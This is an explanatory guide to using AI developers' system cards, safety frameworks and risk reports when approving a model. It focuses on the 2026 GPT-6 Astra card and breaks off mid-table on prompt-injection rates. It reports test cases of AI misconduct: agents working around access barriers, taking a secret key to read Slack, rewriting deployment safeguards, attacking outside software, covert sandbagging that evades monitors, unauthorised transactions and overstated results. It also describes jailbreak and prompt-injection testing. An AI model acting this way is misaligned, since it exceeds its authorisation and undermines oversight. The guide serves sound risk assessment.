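# How Organisations Can Use AI Developers' System Cards, Capability Evaluations and Safeguards Reports

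## What documents do AI developers publish, and what is in them?

A system card is the long document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the developer's tests, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model. The largest developers also publish policies on dangerous capabilities, rules for customers and periodic risk reports, and they give further documents to business customers on request. Developers write most of this material to support their own decisions about release, so an organisation deciding whether to use the model for a particular job needs to know which documents, and which parts of them, are relevant to that decision.

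### From the developer to the end user

Several parties usually stand between the company that trains a model and the person who reads its answers. An insurer that wants help with claims, for example, might use a model trained by a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A cloud company may host the model and sell access to it. A software firm writes the model's instructions, connects it to a claims database and sells the result as a product. The insurer uses that product to answer policyholders, one of whom might type a question about a flooded kitchen.

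The software firm and the insurer are both downstream users because they build on or use a model that someone else made. Both are also deploying organisations, since each uses the model in its own product or operations. One company can have several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and also sells ChatGPT. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, but only the insurer knows what a wrong answer about a claim would cost.

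Readers also need to distinguish the model from the system. The model is the trained network, which takes in text, images or the output of software tools and produces text or commands. The system is the model plus everything the company builds around it, such as standing instructions, tools, filters, monitoring and rules about who may open an account. Anthropic, for example, sells one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

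OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a model's instructions can change a test result. OpenAI tested its models in simulated email, messaging and sales software, on tasks with many chances to make mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. The rate fell to 8.0% when OpenAI added a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to stop and ask the user. The same policy made little difference for Astra (3.4% without it, 3.0% with it). A test result therefore applies to a model with particular instructions and tools, and a customer who changes either has a system that the developer did not test.

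### From model cards to system cards

These documents began with the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a page or two to accompany any trained model. The card would state the model's intended use, data, performance measures and known limits, and above all would break down error rates by group. One worked example was a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, with separate results by age and gender. Such a model does one thing, so its developers can list its uses in advance.

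General-purpose language models do not fit that form, because nobody can list all their uses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long and described how more than 50 outside experts had tested the model for dangers. It was called a "system" card because it covered usage policies and monitoring as well as the model. System cards have since grown much longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, puts the length of Anthropic's June 2026 card at 319 pages.

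The documents have changed in subject as well as length. The 2019 proposal focused on unequal performance between groups of people. OpenAI gives that topic no separate section in the Astra card, which is mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and disobedient agents. A bank or employer worried about discrimination will need information from other sources.

### Inside one card: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and amended it on 9, 22 and 29 September. Ten numbered parts cover Astra. Two later additions cover the cheaper models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a line of always-on agents called dots, which run on Astra. The card opens with a seven-point overview, and OpenAI lists the same points on a separate web page, *Safety Overview*. A manager who must approve a purchase can start with the overview, which includes bad news as well as good. Its fifth point, for example,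 is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

The part on training data, which privacy officers and copyright lawyers will turn to first, is short. OpenAI states that it used diverse datasets, filtered them in part to reduce personal information, and trained the model through reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to reason before it answers, but it does not name its sources. Anthropic is no more forthcoming. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists size, architecture, training data and training methods among what Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Fable 5. The next part, on OpenAI's internal use of Astra, is also short, and few customers need it. The test results follow.

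**Harmful requests.** Anyone who runs a public product needs to know how the model responds when a user asks for something it should not provide. OpenAI built its main test from difficult real conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and measured the share of replies that stayed within its policies. It ran the test without the filters it uses in production, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The same part also covers refusals of harmless requests, which a customer-service team may notice sooner. A school or a games company will want the results for users under 18, which cover six categories, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI ran those tests with its protections for minors switched on.

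**Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, so jailbreak test results matter to staff who deal with abuse of a product. For one test, OpenAI collected prompts that automated attackers had written against GPT models, half of them from an attacker not used in Astra's training. Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks in the high-risk biology set, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. This gap somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. In a harder test, the attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

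In a **prompt injection** attack, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. This part is useful to security engineers before they connect a model to an inbox. On OpenAI's own automated attacks, Astra's average rate of successful defence was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 curated attacks and estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% across 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure because the attacker needs only one of the 15 attempts to work.

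**Health.** Clinical safety staff can use the scores on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models answer clinicians. Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because the grading tends to reward long answers. It revised Astra's health figures on 22 September after finding that it had misconfigured the original runs. An employer with a wellbeing chatbot will find the simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm more useful. OpenAI checked every reply in those conversations, not only the last.

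**Factual errors.** Nearly every deploying organisation cares about factual errors, but the section on them is one of the shortest in the card. OpenAI reran conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a mistake, then counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test consists of cases known to cause trouble, so it doesn't measure the error rate in normal use, and the insurer still does not know how often the model would misstate a policy's terms.

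**Alignment.** The tests in this part check whether a model stays within what its user authorised when nobody is attacking it. In one test the model met a barrier in its working environment, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a deployment script that had allowed only the main branch of the code to go live. These examples may be more useful to an IT manager than the rates, because they point to particular permissions to withhold.

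Outside testers also contribute to this part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra hard security challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went on to attack open-source software outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. AISI reports that the model often suspected it was in a simulation, but AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

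**Monitoring.** Astra writes out a chain of thought, working notes that precede its answer, and a second model can check them for signs of misconduct. OpenAI found this method weaker than before. Astra's notes are shorter and more often omit key evidence, and Astra can change them on request. It followed instructions about the form or content of notes of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments) 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better in most of the tests, but not when OpenAI told Astra to underperform covertly. According to AISI, outside customers see only summaries of the notes, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. This matters for compliance teams that plan to keep reasoning logs as an audit trail.

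**Dangerous capabilities.** OpenAI next tests whether the model could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research. It compares the results with the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework and bases its release decision on them. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the top level, Critical, for cybersecurity. In one trial it found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then adapted the attack to the browser's official release in another 12 hours. Most customers will never ask for this kind of help, but the section can still help a head of security anticipate what attackers may soon have. It also shows biotechnology and security firms where restrictions will affect legitimate work.

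The last main part is a public summary of OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report, without details that would help attackers. It covers refusal training, classifiers that screen conversations, action against suspicious accounts, and special access for vetted users. The engineers who build the product need this part most, because safeguards can interrupt a service. For example, one monitor can pause or end a conversation when it detects an agent straying from its instructions. What the monitor can do depends on which product or programming interface the customer uses to reach the model. Security researchers will look at the effect of vetted access. On a test of building proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders.

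The two additions at the end are easy to overlook, but they matter most to some customers. On the biology jailbreak test where Astra refused 97.3% of attacks, GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. Astra's figure would therefore be misleading in the approval papers of a firm that picks Luna for its price. The pages on dots cover the same model in a different product. When OpenAI raised the number of intervening tasks in a long session from five to ten, the share of samples with moderate breaches of scope rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

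### The other documents a customer may meet

The system card refers repeatedly to the developer's safety framework, a separate document that sets out which safeguards are required at each level of capability. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. A framework contains no test results, but customers need its definitions to understand labels such as "High" or "Critical" in the card.

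Risk reports take a wider view than a single launch, and assess the risk from a company's models at intervals.

Usage policies are shorter and more binding. They set out what customers and their users may not do, and a customer can lose its account if either breaches them. Security certificates concern the company rather than the model. An outside auditor checks how the developer or cloud host protects data and controls access, commonly against the ISO 27001 standard or in a SOC 2 report. A clean report is good evidence that customer records are handled securely, but it does not show whether the model invents facts. Business customers can also request documents that are not on the website, such as the full audit report, terms for processing personal data, or technical documentation, some of which the law requires.

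| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | How often | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | Developer | Researchers, officials, customers | With each major model, with later corrections | Yes |
| Safety framework | Developer | Its own decision-makers, officials, researchers | Occasional revisions | Yes |
| Risk report | Developer | Its own leadership, officials, researchers | Periodically | Usually, sometimes with passages removed |
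| Safeguards report | Developer | Its own safety advisers and leadership | With releases that need strong safeguards | Often only as a summary |
| Usage policy | Developer, sometimes also the cloud host | Customers and end users | When the rules change | Yes |
| Security certificate or audit report | Outside auditor | Customers' security and purchasing staff | Usually a yearly audit | Certificate often, full report under a confidentiality agreement |
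| Documentation on request | Developer or cloud host | Business customers and product builders | At purchase or renewal | No |

### How the cards differ between developers

Anthropic's cards cover most of the same subjects as OpenAI's, in a different order. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the November card by section number: training, the evaluations that the scaling policy requires, cybersecurity, safeguards, the safety of agents (including prompt injection), and a long part on alignment. Unlike OpenAI's Astra card, it also includes an assessment of model welfare, meaning whether the model has interests of its own that deserve care. Anthropic also publishes results on general ability. The change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 mentions Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending business, whereas OpenAI limits the Astra card to safety,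 health and dangerous capabilities. A buyer comparing the two companies should therefore not read a missing section as a bad result.

Google divides this information between documents. In November 2025, it published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro that covers the model's design, data, intended use and limits. It put the tests of dangerous capabilities in a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, so the card alone contains only a small part of the evidence.

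Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not control the systems in which their models are used. Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 gives more detail about the network than the Astra card does, including its size, the amount of training data and the computing time. It leaves much of the work on safeguards to the customer. Meta advises against using the model on its own and points to separate filter models that the customer can install. A customer that runs such a model on its own machines also has to provide the monitoring that OpenAI describes for Astra, because no developer is watching the traffic.

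The newest Anthropic card follows the pattern of earlier ones. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in its training section from earlier editions, and its update on alignment risk describes a change from a previous assessment. Other cards also rely on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relies partly on the comparison that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. For the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card. A reviewer who keeps only the latest card may therefore not have the main evidence, because it is in an older card.

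A system card can change after publication. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after release and, among other changes, removed a quotation that had come from a different model. Anyone who cites a card in an approval should record its date and keep copies of the card and any earlier cards it relies on.

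## How do developers use these documents to decide on a release?

A developer's safety framework links the test results in a system card to the decision to release a model by setting out which safeguards each level of capability requires. Companies began to publish these frameworks in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that have done so. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different terms but follow similar steps. They define a severe harm, set a capability threshold, test the model and judge whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, they choose safeguards, judge whether those are sufficient, and then release the model, restrict it or delay it.

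### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through other policies and safeguards.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria.

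Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous biological agent unlike any known one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

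OpenAI's staff run automated tests of a model's capabilities. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability being tested. The staff use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would also try to bring out everything the model can do. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound. The staff report the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deeper study such as a laboratory trial. No score determines the decision automatically, because the group weighs all the evidence, including flaws in the tests.

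If the model has crossed a threshold, staff then write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match safeguards to each one, and present evidence that the safeguards work. They consider harm by malicious users separately from harm by a misaligned model taking unauthorised actions. They also estimate the residual risk and note the limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, request more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

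For approval, OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it sets no numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an AI safety forum, objects that the policy sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so commits the company to little. The objection is fair, since two reviewers could read the same Safeguards Report, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the policy. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

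The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company denies disbanding the team and says that research leaders for all three categories report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI (2026) also publishes a Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to laws in California and the EU, but it still bases decisions about the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

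### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the company's policy published since May 2024. The newest is version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation (systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings). Google still describes its work on manipulation as exploratory. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harms that are significant but less than severe.

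Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches one. After an alert, experts judge how close the model is to the critical level, and the company draws up a response. If a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case, but the framework does not name the people or committee involved.

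Google's release decision can depend on rivals' models. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. "Acceptable" therefore does not mean an absolute level of safety. Google also acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI notes that its own two reports parallel Anthropic's. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made Risk Reports, which assess its models together, a central part of it.

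Anthropic's risk reports appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August edition has 186 pages and discusses an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on LessWrong, lists the edition's three main subjects as misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. An Anthropic risk report also covers the protection of model weights (the files that make up the trained network) and the monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Much of this concerns risks inside Anthropic that a customer cannot see from the product. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August edition moderately reassuring, assuming the company had not left out its worst findings.

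### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's public decision-making on Astra lasted about four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. OpenAI was already tightening those controls after an earlier incident, not involving Astra, in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

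OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later.

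A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Besides the attack on a browser, Astra found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

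The outside evidence was less clear-cut. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A narrow reading of "many" well-protected systems might have supported a rating of High, but OpenAI chose the rating that placed more requirements on the company.

**Biology and chemistry: High.** OpenAI used four written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It based the indicative thresholds on how well human experts did.

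| Test, in general terms | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column adjusts for the questions Astra declined to answer. A refusal may hide knowledge that an attacker could still extract, so OpenAI counts it as a correct answer and treats the total as an upper bound. Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its unadjusted score and a third, on the test of hands-on knowledge, only with the adjustment.

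OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary because these results do not establish that the model has the capability. The High threshold concerns real help to a novice trying to create a weapon, and OpenAI suspects that a novice's main difficulty is practical laboratory skill, which a written test can only approximate. The company also thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning that capable models now score too high for the tests to be informative. Studies of people working in real laboratories could still change the conclusion. In the meantime, OpenAI applies the safeguards that a High model would need. If the rating is too cautious, some biologists will face unnecessary refusals, a much smaller harm than the one the safeguards are meant to prevent.

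For the Critical level, OpenAI used four other tests, which measure skills related to biological design. Astra passed none of them. Its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and its best score on another test was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary and says that three of them were difficult to choose.

Astra did not reach OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement. A model would reach High if it helped OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. In one test, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real problems from OpenAI's own research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. It scored 78%, clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still below the indicative threshold.

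A finding that a model is below a threshold assumes that the model did its best in the tests. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide the fact, OpenAI's monitors usually missed it, and the company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing this covertly. This is a reason to put less weight on results below the thresholds than on those above them, although the experiment does not show that Astra underperformed in the capability tests.

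After rating the model, OpenAI judged its safeguards. For cybersecurity, it planned for three disasters: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at financial institutions. Four private companies tried to get past the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it added protections against them. The Safety Advisory Group then made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Anyone could use Astra, but OpenAI at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later.

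This decision did not entirely follow the written policy. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document in August 2026. OpenAI released Astra just over two weeks later. It did not ignore the policy, since it had paused parts of the work and described stricter controls in its announcements. But the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard that an outsider could use to check the decision.

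On 18 November, OpenAI published more about its safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). They include training without an internet connection and a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

The ratings apply to individual models. OpenAI treats the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna as High in both cybersecurity and biology, and gives them the safeguards it designed for the GPT-5.6 models. A customer that moves from Astra to Luna to save money therefore also gets different safeguards.

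### One model in two forms: Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's releases show how a company can restrict access to part of a model's abilities without withholding the whole model. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos-class model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners. Wider access would depend on whether the company could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The main concern was cyberattacks. In later testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in Windows.

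Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the vetted partners who already had the earlier model. Both products use the same model, so the decision was about safeguards and access.

Fable relies mainly on classifiers, automated filters that look for risky requests. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a request triggers a classifier, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Anthropic considered the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". That average covers every kind of user, and a security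 firm would probably trigger the classifiers far more often than an insurer.

With Mythos, Anthropic lifts some of these filters and relies more on knowing who the users are. It can also adjust access by subject: in June, according to the business technology site VKTR, it planned a programme for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity. An organisation that wants fewer restrictions therefore has to show that it has a legitimate need and can be trusted with the particular ability. It may also have to wait, because at the June release Anthropic had no clear date for a standard application process.

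The conditions of a release can also affect work unrelated to weapons or hacking. At first, Fable 5 gave weaker help with some AI research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* reports that, after strong criticism, Anthropic changed this so that the model either refuses or passes the request to a less capable model, and notifies the user in both cases. A customer that tests Fable on ordinary tasks might not see this until an engineer tries something new.

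### What approval means for a customer

When a developer approves a release under its framework, it has judged that severe harm is acceptably unlikely across all the model's users. An insurer can therefore avoid repeating tests on biological weapons, which it lacks the experts to run. But if the model wrongly told ten thousand policyholders that they had flood cover, the insurer could face heavy losses and regulatory action. That damage would be far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI could follow its framework correctly without considering the case.

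For the same reason, the capability ratings are a poor guide to quality. Astra's Critical rating does not make it a worse choice for handling claims than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to work around a barrier or exceed its instructions. A model below every threshold might still make mistakes with figures or be bad at following a company's rules.

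The ratings are more useful for anticipating restrictions. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first disrupt work more than it ultimately intended, and might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The insurer's agent could stop halfway through a batch of claims because of a safeguard against cyberattacks. Someone deciding whether to approve the product needs to know how much such an interruption would matter.

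Approval also depends on how the developer expects to offer the model. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment if the company makes a significant change, such as letting customers train the model further or releasing its weights. It has no equivalent step for when a customer changes its own product. If the insurer first uses Astra to summarise claims and later lets it issue payments, the risk to policyholders changes considerably, and the insurer has to assess that change itself.

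## What do the published test results say about a particular use?

An insurer that wants to let Astra issue payments can use a test in the system card to learn which mistakes to guard against, and whether another model would make more of them. In the test, which OpenAI ran in simulated office software, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of cases, even with instructions on when to ask first. The insurer cannot multiply 4.3% by its monthly payments to forecast its losses, because OpenAI chose tasks in which mistakes were likely.

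Anyone who wants to use a published figure in this way needs the answers to five questions.

1. Did the developer test the model alone, or together with its safeguards?
2. Were the cases typical of ordinary use, or did the testers choose them because they were hard?
3. What tools, instructions and reasoning effort did the model have?
4. What did the testers count as a success or a failure?
5. How much might the figure change if the developer ran the test again?

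Developers usually answer most of these near the number, often in a sentence that gets lost when someone copies the number into a slide.

Safeguards can make a model look better or worse, depending on what the customer cares about. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen conversations in its products, so the results probably overstate what an abuser could get from those products. The results also leave out any harmless requests that the classifiers would wrongly block. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on, and it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. A biology laboratory that moved from Sol to Astra would probably see more of its legitimate requests fail.

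### Mistakes in a simulated office

OpenAI deliberately made the tasks in its office test easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without its confirmation policy, which users get by default.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
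|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Getting round a restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

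For the insurer, the separate rows are more useful than the overall rate. With the policy, Astra's unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). This may be because an agent can easily recognise a payment and stop to ask, but has no reason to ask before sharing a file if it has misjudged who is allowed to see it. Based on these results, the insurer should require approval for payments and protect policyholders' records in another way, such as by limiting which files the agent can open.

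The rows also have different denominators. Sol's rate for transactions without the policy is twice its overall rate, which is possible only if OpenAI calculated it over only some of the tasks, presumably those that gave the model a chance to spend money. The 4.3% is therefore not a share of all the treacherous tasks in this test, let alone of all office tasks.

OpenAI publishes these rates without the number of tasks or a margin of error, so small differences deserve little weight. If there were 500 tasks in each group, chance alone could move a rate of 4.4% by nearly two percentage points in either direction. The difference between the two data-leak rates could then be due to chance, and even the fall in unauthorised transactions would be only borderline statistically significant. The gap between 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra is much too large to be due to chance.

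None of this gives the insurer a rate for its own work, because nobody knows how many of its tasks are as treacherous as those in OpenAI's test. If one task in a hundred is, and Astra makes no mistakes on the rest, the insurer would see three unintended outcomes in 10,000 tasks at the test's rate of 3.0%. If one task in five were that treacherous, it would see 60. The difference comes entirely from the insurer's workload, which OpenAI has never seen.

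Comparisons between models are safer because both models faced the same tasks, but the size of the improvement depends on the set-up. Astra's overall rate is 82% lower than Sol's without the confirmation policy and 62.5% lower with it. On its product page for business customers, OpenAI reports an 89% reduction, from a test of the "hardest business scenarios" that it ran while it was still training Astra. All three percentages can be correct, but a customer whose agent will use the confirmation policy should expect a reduction closer to 62.5%.

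A harder test can produce a lower failure rate if it counts fewer outcomes as failures. OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents, on only the office tasks most likely to go wrong, and reported a rate of 0.84%, but this time it counted only severe outcomes. The 0.84% and 3.0% rates are based on different definitions of failure, so comparing them doesn't show that dots are safer than Astra in other products. When OpenAI ran the harder tasks on Astra in Codex, its coding agent, and again counted only severe outcomes, the rate was only slightly higher than for dots.

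The card's closest measure of ordinary work is the replay of past Codex tasks, which OpenAI did not select for difficulty. Serious misbehaviour was rare for both models, but the monitor flagged milder problems, such as overstating what the model had achieved, in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Astra did better than Sol overall, but the monitor flagged it more often for searching for passwords and keys. An insurer with credentials stored on the same systems should care more about that category than about the total. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, mostly programmers, and the company warns against reading the results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

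### What an attack success rate of 8.5% can mean

On Gray Swan's prompt injection test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. A scenario is one task with one place where an attacker can plant text. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and one of them is a fake advertisement with hidden instructions.

The attacks come from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one competition in the series, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers kept a selection of the successful attacks for later tests, so every attack in that set had already succeeded against at least one model. The competitors also knew more than most criminals would, because they could read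 the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance to influence the agent, rather than as the frequency of successful attacks in the real world.

An attacker who writes to an insurer can send more than 15 emails, so the insurer needs to know what happens after that. The answer depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios. Suppose first that every attempt in every scenario has the same chance of success, p, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 fail is (1 − p)¹⁵, so

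1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.085

and p is about 0.6%. Over 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. For Sol, the same calculation gives about 2.1% per attempt and 88% over 100.

If Astra instead always fails in 8.5% of the scenarios and never fails in the others, the rate stays at 8.5% however many attempts the attacker makes. Many patterns between these two are possible. The middle row below shows one, in which Astra is fairly vulnerable in a tenth of the scenarios and perfectly secure in the rest.

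| Assumption about Astra | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
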